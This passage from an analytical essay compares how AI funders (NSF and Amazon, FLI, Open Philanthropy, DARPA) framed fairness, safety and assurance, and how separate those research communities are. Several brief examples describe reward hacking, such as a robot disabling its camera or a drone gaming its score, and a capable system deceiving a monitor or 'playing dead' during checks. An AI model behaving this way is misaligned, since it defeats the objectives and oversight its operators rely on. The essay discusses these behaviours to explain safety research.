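Amazon had a direct interest in how researchers measure bias. Shortly before the programme began, outside researchers found that Amazon's facial recognition software was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon disputed their methods and said they hadn't tested its latest version.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the partnership in *Nature* in May 2019. His article, which also appears as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI*, argues that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process and undermining public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. He noted that the programme's $7.6 million equalled 0.03 per cent of Amazon's research and development spending in 2018. Amazon's cost was even lower, because NSF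 was paying half. Benkler knew that Amazon wouldn't choose the winners, but thought it still had contractual and technical means to promote projects that suited it.

Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington, who studies research funding, was more worried that researchers who didn't want Amazon's money would have to stay out of a federal programme designed for their subject. In VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, he suggested that Amazon should "just give money to the National Science Foundation". That would have kept the funding and removed the separate contracts, and it's hard to see what research would have been lost. Weber also said that Amazon would learn who had applied, but under the 2019 call, Amazon would get only summary numbers about unsuccessful applicants.

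AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reproduces NSF's reply to Benkler, which repeated the rules on selection and advice and said that the results would be open to everyone, including other companies. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF added that university researchers need companies' data, computing power and knowledge of how people use AI systems. Natarajan likewise wrote that Amazon had to work closely with academics to keep biases in data out of its systems. These are good reasons for cooperation, but they don't explain why Amazon had to pay the researchers directly. Money was a more practical reason, as the government had proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than $1 billion for 2020, and Bill Howe, also at the University of Washington, called the new funding "really quite huge" for a neglected subject.

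### Whether company money changes the research

Many researchers in this field have received money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 33 who had published on the ethics of AI. Of these, 19 (58 per cent) had received awards or grants from large technology companies. The number rises to 32 when past jobs, internships and support during a PhD are included.

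Among AI professors in general, 48 of 83 had received such awards or grants, also 58 per cent, so working on ethics made no visible difference to who took company money. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the tobacco industry and cite the NSF programme as an example, but they stress that they can't prove any intention to influence academics. They counted how many researchers were exposed to company money and did not measure its effect on their work. They also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were its own employees.

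Other evidence is mixed. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, analysed almost 11,000 papers from three leading conferences. Industry papers addressed social impact as much as academic ones did, which counts against the objection. But researchers rarely disclosed conflicts of interest, which makes any influence harder to detect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers, reports that research funded by large technology companies increasingly cites other research with the same kind of funding. Money could plausibly separate research communities in this way, but the paper is about AI in general, and researchers with the same funder may simply work on the same problems.

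The evidence closest to fairness research comes from *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022). FAccT is the field's main conference, and large technology companies sponsored it in each of its first three years. Laufer and colleagues found that the conference's papers concentrated heavily on machine learning and mathematical fairness, at the expense of policy and governance. In their survey of people in the field, some said that industry had too much influence, but only 60 of the 918 people contacted responded.

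A narrow, mathematical view of fairness suits companies, because they can adopt a formula without changing what they sell or to whom. But computer scientists are likely to take that view anyway. NSF required every project to have a lead researcher with computer science expertise and to show "computational innovation", and would probably have done so without Amazon.

The list of winners doesn't settle the question either. Several projects were useful to Amazon, such as one on speech recognition for people with regional accents or disabilities. Others could have been awkward for it, such as a Columbia University study of discrimination in online advertising and pricing, and a Carnegie Mellon project that taught the public to find faults in companies' products. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge an NSF award whose number is 13 away from the Carnegie Mellon award's, so it is probably from the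 same programme. If so, Amazon helped to pay for a study that published complaints about the technology industry's influence. NSF seems to have protected the selection well, but nobody can count the proposals that researchers didn't write because Amazon's name was in the title.

### Foundations that paid for AI ethics

Philanthropic money for AI went to this field as well as to long-term risks. The largest early effort was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which started in January 2017 with $27 million. That was almost four times the total for FLI's 37 projects, and more than NSF and Amazon together planned to spend on fairness. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation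 and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

The fund's main recipients were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Benkler was a co-director. His centre therefore also depended partly on technology fortunes, although a founder's personal gift creates a weaker conflict of interest than a payment from a company whose products the recipient studies. Foundations had other conflicts too. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, also sat on the boards of the Knight and MacArthur foundations, according to an article republished by Transcend Media Service.

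The MacArthur Foundation and NSF both helped to pay for *Four Years of FAccT*. The Rockefeller Foundation's *AI1 Shaping Our Integrated Future* (2020) collects essays on governing AI from 14 participants in its meetings. These foundations had much the same legal freedom as Open Philanthropy to fund unusual work, but they chose to fund work on discrimination, accountability and public oversight. Being a philanthropy was evidently not enough to lead a funder to alignment. Open Philanthropy funded alignment because it ranked causes by how bad the worst outcomes could be.

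### NSF's priorities in 2025

The 2021 call was the last, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, NSF announced that it was ending grants that didn't fit its new priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It ended more than a thousand within a few weeks, but it is unclear how many were about fairness in AI. The programme's awards lasted up to three years and the last began in 2022, so most had probably finished by then.

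The change matters more for new proposals. In 2022 NSF and Amazon funded a project at the University of Connecticut on false and biased health information that harms minority groups, a subject that would now fall under both headings. NSF also said that research should not favour some groups of people over others. A study of whether a program makes more mistakes about one group doesn't favour anyone, but researchers proposing one have to name the groups and explain why the difference matters. According to press reports from early 2025, NSF staff were searching existing grants for a list of words that included "biases" and "inclusion". In its 2019 call, NSF had asked for research on "adverse biases" and "considerations of inclusivity", wording that applicants now had a reason to avoid.

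## How the funders' vocabularies differed

The table compares what the funders told applicants: the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015, Open Philanthropy in 2021, DARPA in its 2016 and 2017 briefings, and NSF and Amazon in 2019.

| Programme | Failure feared | Who is harmed | Is the specification assumed correct? | System imagined | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | A system meets its requirements but does something unwanted, or people can't correct it | Society, and in the worst case humanity | No | Anything from a self-driving car to AI that outperforms people | Expert reviewers' estimate of impact per dollar |
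| Open Philanthropy | A system pursues goals its designers didn't intend and seeks power | Humanity | No | Deep-learning systems more capable than their designers | An argument that the result makes a takeover less likely |
| DARPA, Explainable AI | A user trusts a wrong output or rejects a right one | The user, and people affected by the user's decisions | Mostly yes | Software that sorts images and video, or a simulated drone | Experiments with users |
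| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | A vehicle breaks a safety rule in unfamiliar conditions | People nearby, and the mission | Mostly yes | A ship, aircraft or car with trained components | Proofs, monitors, assurance cases and fewer physical trials |
| NSF and Amazon | A system treats some groups worse than others | Groups that differ in age, gender, income, health and so on | No | Software for speech, vision, logistics or decisions | Measures that the applicants choose, plus tests in real systems |

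NSF and Amazon approached the specification more as Open Philanthropy did than as DARPA did, although NSF and DARPA are both government agencies. In its 2017 slides on Assured Autonomy, DARPA gave the example of an unmanned ship that must follow international rules for avoiding collisions. Those rules already exist, so engineers only have to show that the ship obeys them. NSF and Amazon had no such rules for fairness, because definitions of it can contradict each other.

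DARPA's example gets harder in its later phases, when the ship learns by trial and error how to trail a vessel that is trying to escape. Whoever decides what to reward the ship for could get it wrong. DARPA's slides list safer learning methods and monitors that enforce hard limits, but no research on choosing the reward. They also include a Pentagon advisory board's warning about "high-regret, unintended consequences", which is close to the language Open Philanthropy used.

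The funders also differed in how easily anyone could check success. DARPA had numerical targets. NSF returned proposals without review if they had no section on evaluation, but it let applicants choose their own measures. Nobody can directly measure whether a research project has made an AI takeover less likely, so Open Philanthropy had to judge arguments.

### One drone, five questions

Suppose a drone delivers medical supplies and chooses which clinic to serve first. It earns one point per delivery. A round trip takes 20 minutes to a clinic in town and 80 minutes to a clinic in the mountains. In an eight-hour day the drone can make 24 deliveries in town or 6 in the mountains, so as long as the town keeps ordering, it will never fly to the mountains. Here is roughly what each funder would have asked:

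- **FLI:** If the drone provably follows its delivery rule, will patients get what they need? If not, can people still correct it?
- **Open Philanthropy:** If the system became much better at planning than any human dispatcher, how could people train it to care about patients' health and not about its score?
- **DARPA, Explainable AI:** Can a dispatcher tell from the drone's explanation when to overrule its choice?
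- **DARPA, Assured Autonomy:** Can engineers prove that the drone will always keep enough charge to return, and can it detect when wind or cold makes the proof invalid?
- **NSF and Amazon:** Do mountain patients wait longer than equally ill patients in town, and which measure of waiting should count?

A researcher working on NSF's question would quickly find the neglected clinic by comparing waiting times. A dispatcher might find it too, if the drone's explanation was "nearest clinic first". The proof about battery charge would not reveal it, because the drone breaks no flight rule by staying in town. Researchers funded by FLI or Open Philanthropy would recognise a badly chosen goal, but they would also want a solution that still works for a more capable system, which might raise its score by persuading the town's clinics to order one bandage at a time.

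### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, two months before DARPA's call on explainable AI, a group of researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to describe safety in the ordinary terms of machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that discussing superintelligence could lead to unnecessary speculation. They wrote about accidents instead, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their example was a robot that cleans an office:

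- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
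- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designers chose the wrong objective. In the phone case, they know what they want but can't practically check it often enough. In the last two, the objective is right, but the robot learns badly or from the wrong data.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested solutions and explained how they might fail. To prevent side effects, designers could subtract a penalty for changing the room:

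score = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here d is the difference between the room's present state, s, and its starting state, s₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The robot would now spare the vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving chairs, because it loses points for every change. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

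A third idea was to limit the robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can bring about. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes offers only two outcomes, pressed or not pressed, so by this measure it gives the robot very little influence.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was a fairly successful attempt at a common language. It restated side effects and reward hacking, both of which FLI would have classed as validity problems, so that a machine-learning student could run experiments on them. FLI had paid for part of the work through Paul Christiano's grant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its example of a cleaning robot to explain the subject.

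The vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reached DARPA only in part, if at all. DARPA's 2017 slides mention safe reinforcement learning and shifts in the data, but not side effects or reward hacking. "Concrete Problems" noted that exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, so DARPA could easily have taken those ideas from earlier work.

The list also left out fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which Amodei and colleagues called "related problems", though they expected useful overlap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five definitions with real cases and looks for what they miss. One weakness is that the definition of an accident begins with a designer with an objective in mind, but a delivery drone may have to satisfy a health ministry, a company and dozens of clinics that all want different things.

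### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and expanded the list. It divided the field into four parts: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the way people use systems). Systemic safety includes using AI to defend computer networks and to help leaders make better decisions.

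Alignment was now one part of safety, and the other parts covered much of what DARPA paid for. Hendrycks, who had fellowships from both NSF and Open Philanthropy, and his co-authors also borrowed from safety engineering. They argued that AI researchers shouldn't leave safety until later, citing a report for the Defense Department which found that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development.

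Most usefully, they showed how the parts depend on each other. Suppose a network looks at photographs of parcels delivered by a drone and scores how well the drone did. An attacker who wants to fool the network searches for an image that gets a high score by mistake. A drone that learns by maximising the score does much the same search, and may find that a parcel in a ditch scores well when photographed from above. The first case is usually called a robustness problem and the second an alignment problem. Both come from errors in the scoring network, so making that network harder to fool would help with both.

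*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes the 2021 list as a wider view of safety than the 2016 one. The 2021 list still excluded fairness as a research area, although Hendrycks and colleagues strongly supported that research and named fairness among the values a system should learn. Some later writers adopted the four headings but did not keep them together. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) discusses robustness, monitoring and systemic safety under one problem, alignment under another, and unequal effects on social groups elsewhere.

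### Verification

In 2015 FLI and DARPA meant the same thing by "verification". Russell and colleagues cited examples such as seL4, an operating system core that engineers had checked mathematically against its specification. They also explained that AI is harder to verify because a programmer knows exactly how the computer works, but a robot's designer knows only part of the world the robot will operate in.

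Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy still listed verification as a research problem in 2016. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that year, Amodei and colleagues praised the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance but wrote that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. DARPA set out to change that in 2017. Open Philanthropy left verification out of its 2021 call for proposals, so the two funders appear to have diverged on it.

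Researchers interested in long-term safety never completely dropped verification. Chongli Qin of DeepMind, for example, gave a talk to an effective altruism audience on making sure that algorithms satisfy desirable specifications. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted better "certifications", a narrower kind of proof that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer.

Researchers have since returned to the broader ambition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. This closely resembles the "if φ, then ψ" statement that Russell and colleagues wanted to prove in 2015, with the world model as φ and the specification as ψ. Either could still be wrong. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, puts formal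 verification in the same category as decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), both of which MIRI worked on.

### Assurance

Safety engineers use "assurance" to mean a conclusion that somebody has to justify. *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, which Wang and Englander wrote for an institute at Johns Hopkins University, follows this usage. DARPA's slides define the term more loosely, as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", but the programme required an assurance case to support the declaration. With support from DARPA's successor programme, Bloomfield and Rushby applied the engineering tradition to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They wrote that testing alone is not enough for assurance.

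DeepMind used "assurance" differently. In 2018 its safety researchers divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. By assurance they meant monitoring a system and enforcing limits on it while it runs, for example by being able to switch it off. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* lists the same three areas. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy helped to start, also adopted them but redefined assurance. In its *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, which is close to what DARPA called explainable AI.

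The engineering and DeepMind meanings of "assurance" overlap. One of the three research areas in DARPA's programme was "assurance monitoring and control", which included monitors that enforce safety limits. For DARPA, however, a monitor supplied evidence for a larger argument that a system was safe, while in DeepMind's scheme monitoring and enforcement were themselves the assurance. Calling a drone "assured" could therefore mean that there is a documented argument for its safety, or only that it can be monitored and switched off.

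### Explainable and interpretable

DARPA wanted explainable AI for end users such as analysts and drone operators. In its 2016 slides, it used "interpretable models" to name just one technical strategy, building models that people can read directly. Even for an interpretable model, DARPA also wanted an interface that explained it to people who weren't engineers.

Alignment researchers more often want to help the developer or auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it. This changes what counts as a good result. A 200-page account of how the delivery drone's network ranks clinics might be excellent for an auditor with a month to read it. A dispatcher with ten seconds needs one sentence, which could leave out a hidden fault that the auditor would want to find.

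The usage isn't consistent, even within one group of researchers. Amodei and colleagues called the subject "transparency" and left it out of their five problems, although Chris Olah, a co-author, already worked on it and later wrote Open Philanthropy's description of interpretability research. NSF and Amazon asked for interfaces that improve the "human interpretability" of opaque technologies, where "interpretable" means roughly what DARPA meant by "explainable".

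### Robust

The Future of Life Institute gave "robust" its widest meaning in its 2015 call, which described AI as robust if its benefits are guaranteed. By that standard, the drone that never visits the mountains isn't robust, however well it flies. Under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, the same drone could be very robust if it behaved the same way in sunshine, in a storm and under attack.

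Karnofsky used "robust" in two ways in a single list. He wanted learning systems that are robust to differences between the reward designers write and the one they intend, and machine learning that is robust to large changes in its inputs. Only the first is about having the right goal. In Assured Autonomy, DARPA was mostly concerned with changed conditions and hostile surroundings. NSF and Amazon didn't list robustness as a topic, but they asked for algorithms that adjust quickly to differences between groups of people.

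### One problem with several names

Wang and Englander point out that researchers call the same problem out-of-distribution robustness, generalisation, domain shift or distributional shift. A simple calculation shows that the fairness programme's interest in differences between groups can be added to their list.

Suppose 10 per cent of the drone's training photographs show fog, but half of its real flights are in fog. The network is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 80 per cent in fog. On the training photographs its average accuracy is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80, or 97.1 per cent. To estimate its accuracy in service, engineers can weight each photograph by how common its conditions are in service divided by how common they were in training:

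weight = p*(x) / p₀(x)

A foggy photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a clear one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average is 89.5 per cent. Amodei and colleagues discuss this method and its main weakness, the assumption that the right answer for a given input stays the same in both settings. Engineers can't test this assumption without new labelled data. The method also fails if the training data included no foggy photographs, because the weight would be infinite.

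If "fog" were replaced with "rural patients" and "clear air" with "urban patients", the arithmetic would be identical, but researchers would probably report it differently. A robustness researcher wants to know that accuracy will fall to 89.5 per cent, while a fairness researcher wants to know the gap between 99 and 80. More varied training data could help with both, so the two differ mainly in wording, and also in which number matters.

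Several other problems also had more than one name:

| Problem | Names |
|---|---|
| The stated goal isn't the intended one | Validity (FLI); reward hacking and side effects (Amodei and colleagues); specification (DeepMind); alignment (Open Philanthropy) |
| People need to know when to overrule a system | Appropriate trust (DARPA); calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
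| An attacker has hidden a trigger in a network | Poisoning, studied under explainable AI (DARPA); backdoors, under monitoring (Hendrycks and colleagues) |

### Problems that only one side funded

Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the words. Suppose a monitor grounds the drone whenever it leaves its permitted airspace. An assurance engineer has to consider whether the monitor is accurate and fast enough. An alignment researcher also has to consider whether a very capable system would learn to deceive the monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being monitored. They "played dead" during the check and behaved differently afterwards, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem.

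DARPA wanted safety in "adversarial environments", by which it meant adversaries outside the vehicle. Russell and colleagues had also written about defending against attacks from "within" a system. In these programmes, mainly philanthropic funders took up that idea, paying for research on systems that resist shutdown, deceive their trainers, or do work too difficult for people to judge. DARPA came closest to addressing correction in its Explainable AI slides, which listed users' ability to correct a system's errors as "extra credit". Both kinds of funder supported work on value learning, with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledging support from DARPA as well as FLI.

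DARPA paid for large experiments on how people understand explanations, and for assurance cases that software keeps up to date during operation. Neither was a priority for FLI or Open Philanthropy. NSF and Amazon funded research on competing formulas for fairness. FLI did not list that subject among its 2015 example topics, and Open Philanthropy did not include it in its 2021 call. The omission had more to do with the size of the expected harm than with the kind of mistake, because a drone that ignores the mountains to collect more points is also pursuing a badly chosen goal.

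## How separate the research communities were, and why

Funding acknowledgements, conferences, citations and co-authorship are a more direct test of separation than the wording of a call for proposals. Funders can use different words and still pay the same people, and researchers with different funders can still read one another's papers and meet at the same conferences.

### Researchers with both kinds of funder

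In their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and two DARPA funding sources, the SIMPLEX (Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery) programme and a Defense Sciences Office contract. Neither name refers to safety. They also thanked the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, so money from both FLI and Open Philanthropy may have gone into a paper that DARPA supported.

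André Platzer moved from one funder to the other with much the same research. FLI had paid him to make proofs about cars and aircraft easier. Such proofs depend on a model of the machine's motion that may be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses this weakness by starting with several models and a proof for each. The machine may take only actions that are safe under every model not yet ruled out, and it discards a model when the machine's actual motion contradicts it.

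Suppose a car's controller has two models of the road, one dry and one wet. The car can slow by 6 metres per second every second on a dry road, but only by 3 on a wet one. At 30 metres per second, it needs 75 metres to stop if the road is dry and 150 if it is wet. The controller has to leave 150 metres until braking shows that the road is dry. One version of the method gives priority to actions that rule out models, such as an early tap on the brakes. The guarantee holds only if one of the models is right.

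DARPA sponsored this work under a contract with a 2018 number. Its Assured Autonomy programme began that year, so the money probably came from there. The software was KeYmaera X, which Platzer had helped develop during his FLI grant.

Thomas Dietterich combined FLI's money with NSF's. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), which he co-wrote, acknowledges both funders and a gift from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The paper is about detecting "aliens", objects of a kind missing from the training data. For example, a program that sorts photographs of insects should flag a species it wasn't trained on. The program scores each photograph for strangeness, and the difficulty is choosing a cutoff without any labelled aliens.

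Dietterich and his co-authors used a clean set of photographs and a mixed set in which a known share, α, are aliens. If c is the share of clean photographs that score below some cutoff and m is the share of mixed ones, then:

share of aliens below the cutoff = [m − (1 − α)c] / α

With α at 10 per cent, c at 95 per cent and m at 86 per cent, the cutoff would miss 5 per cent of the aliens and raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of the ordinary insects. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent. This is recognisably the project on "unknown unknowns" that Dietterich had proposed to FLI, and NSF also funded it.

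Researchers could even use government money for work they called alignment. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), from laboratories in Texas and Berkeley, lists support from NSF and the research offices of the US Navy, Air Force and Army, but no philanthropic funder.

The evidence is weaker for two other FLI grantees. Both of Percy Liang's safety grants came from philanthropies. Carnegie Mellon, Manuela Veloso's university, worked on her subject under the Explainable AI programme, but this does not establish that she received funding from it.

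A handful of examples can show that such overlap was possible and that nobody had to choose a side to get funding, but not how common the overlap was. Most of the people involved were professors who ran established laboratories and routinely combined several grants. The overlap was probably much smaller at the extremes, between MIRI's logicians and the engineers who tested Boeing's aircraft.

### Where they published

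Fairness researchers have had their own conferences since 2018, when FAccT and AIES (on AI, ethics and society) began. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. The field has workshops instead. WAISE, for safety engineers, started in 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. SafeAI and AISafety started in 2019 at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI respectively. Workshops are weaker institutions than conferences, but outsiders can attend them more easily.

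Alignment researchers often published preprints or wrote on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. This was quick and let people without academic posts take part. But an assurance engineer who searched the usual journals would have missed much of this work, and a blog post does little for a young academic's career. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and so avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

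AI safety research is also hard to count because it appears in different venues. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that no authoritative journal or standard category marks out the field. It therefore had to write its own definition, which it tested by having staff label articles.

### What citations show

Helen Toner, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to the Georgetown think tank CSET, looked for safety research in CSET's map of scientific papers, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), she and Acharya searched the map for words related to robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers used such words and at least half were about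 AI. After reading samples of titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Mostly inputs designed to fool a network |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Ways to understand networks or extract rules from them |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

All the reward-learning clusters were in human-robot interaction research. Their three most-cited papers dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009, long before FLI's grants. Much of the work seemed to be about making robots respond better to individual users, and Toner and Acharya thought it fitted the idea of AI safety less well than the other two areas did.

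They also found a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. Among its most-cited works were Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ray Kurzweil's book on the "singularity" and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". "Concrete Problems" was meant to restate worries about AI as ordinary problems in machine learning. It was widely cited, but its citations surprisingly placed it among books about the far future.

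This is fairly good evidence that people who wrote about AI risk in general formed a different literature from the technical researchers. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because the clusters don't show who paid for the research. Open Philanthropy also influenced the categories, since Toner and Acharya defined them using three documents, one of which was its list of example topics for PhD fellows. They did not search for fairness as an area.

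Toner and Acharya estimated that safety made up less than 1 per cent of AI research. A later Georgetown count, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, put it at 2 per cent. A field this small could look isolated just because most AI researchers worked on something else.

### What co-authorship shows

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They called a paper "pure" safety if all its matching keywords came from their safety list, "pure" ethics if all came from their ethics list, and mixed if it had keywords from both. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers. They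 reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within a single group, and described the result as a schism.

The 83.1 per cent figure can't show how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together, because its definitions rule out any paper co-written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author. Anyone with both safety and ethics keywords on record is classed as mixed. If a safety researcher and a fairness researcher write a paper containing only safety keywords, the fairness researcher becomes mixed. If it contains only ethics keywords, the safety researcher does, and if it contains both, they both do.

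Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels. But co-authors share papers and therefore tend to share labels, so real labels would produce more same-group collaboration than shuffled ones in almost any field.

But they also found that 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, or 51 per cent, were mixed. This probably overstates the contact between the fields, because a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed. Still, it is hard to describe the two communities as completely separate when half of their regular authors have used both vocabularies.

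They also measured how many co-authors it takes to link one person to another. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The labelling problem affects this gap too, so the true gap may be smaller. The links between the groups depended heavily on a few people, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appearing on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains. The figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics, because most research networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections.

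### What the texts show

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The 1,770 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier survey, which they extended with papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists from the two fields were.

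The average similarity between the two fields' papers rose over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for part of the recent rise by making all abstracts sound alike. The trend is still some evidence against the view that separate funding was steadily driving the fields apart.

One of the two also read every title and abstract and sorted the papers by topic. Researchers in both ethics and safety worried about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, poorly documented training data, changing conditions and malicious use. Few papers outside ethics dealt with people's ability to challenge automated decisions or with software that manages workers, and few outside safety dealt with self-improving systems or with outsiders who tamper with a system's rewards.

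Little of this evidence concerns assurance engineers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out safety research on particular applications, such as electrical grids, which would exclude much of the work DARPA paid for. Roytburg and Miller didn't include the engineers' own conferences. The divide between alignment and fairness is therefore the best measured, though the divide between alignment and assurance matters as much for comparing philanthropic and government programmes.

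The evidence for that second divide is mostly testimony. In their 2023 survey of assurance techniques, Ellis and colleagues treated AI safety as one sub-field among several. They had evidently read the other side's work, and thought its methods would not be enough to assure an autonomous machine, but that a machine trained with them would probably do better in tests.

### How the AI safety community formed

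In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, trace the community concerned with existential risk to the early 2000s. They argue that it grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

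In their account, four activities sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, take a job at an AI company on the advice of people met there, and follow new research on the forums. By then the student's friends, employer and reading would all come from one community, and the student would naturally use its vocabulary.

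Funding contributed to the separation between the research communities but didn't start it. Ahmed and her colleagues write that the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, strengthened the AI safety community in 2022. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on. This suggests that it didn't depend on any one donor, although Open Philanthropy was still paying for much of the work.

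The study covers only the safety community in depth, so it can't show that this community was unusually closed. Fairness researchers also have shared moral convictions, favourite books and informal job networks.

### Why the communities separated

Much of the separation predated the large funding programmes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) described separate groups working on related problems in June 2016, before Open Philanthropy had made its large grants and before either of DARPA's programmes had started. Engineers who studied the safety of physical systems had mostly not looked at modern machine learning. MIRI worked at what the paper described as a more philosophical level, and other researchers studied fairness, misuse and transparency. The age of the papers central to reward learning also fits this explanation.

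Inherited research traditions explain the separation less well for new subjects. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, so researchers had no older tradition to keep them apart. Robustness was also useful to everyone, and nearly every funder came to support it. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes several NSF and DARPA efforts in the area, and Open Philanthropy also made grants for it.

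The funders' missions explain more of the remaining separation. Funders with similar aims tended to support similar work whether they were public or private, and funders with different aims tended to diverge even when both were private. The MacArthur Foundation, which is private, and NSF, which is public, both supported research on fairness, while Open Philanthropy, also private, put its AI money mainly into catastrophic risks. Research on systems that deceive their trainers or resist shutdown depended on funders who thought such systems were worth worrying about in advance.

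**Beliefs about timing** divided Open Philanthropy and the White House's advisers less than the question of whether a small chance of a very large change should affect present priorities. Open Philanthropy talked about the next 20 years and the advisers talked about decades, but the two forecasts were closer than they sound. Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, which left up to 90 per cent for later or never. Someone who expected it to take decades could have agreed.

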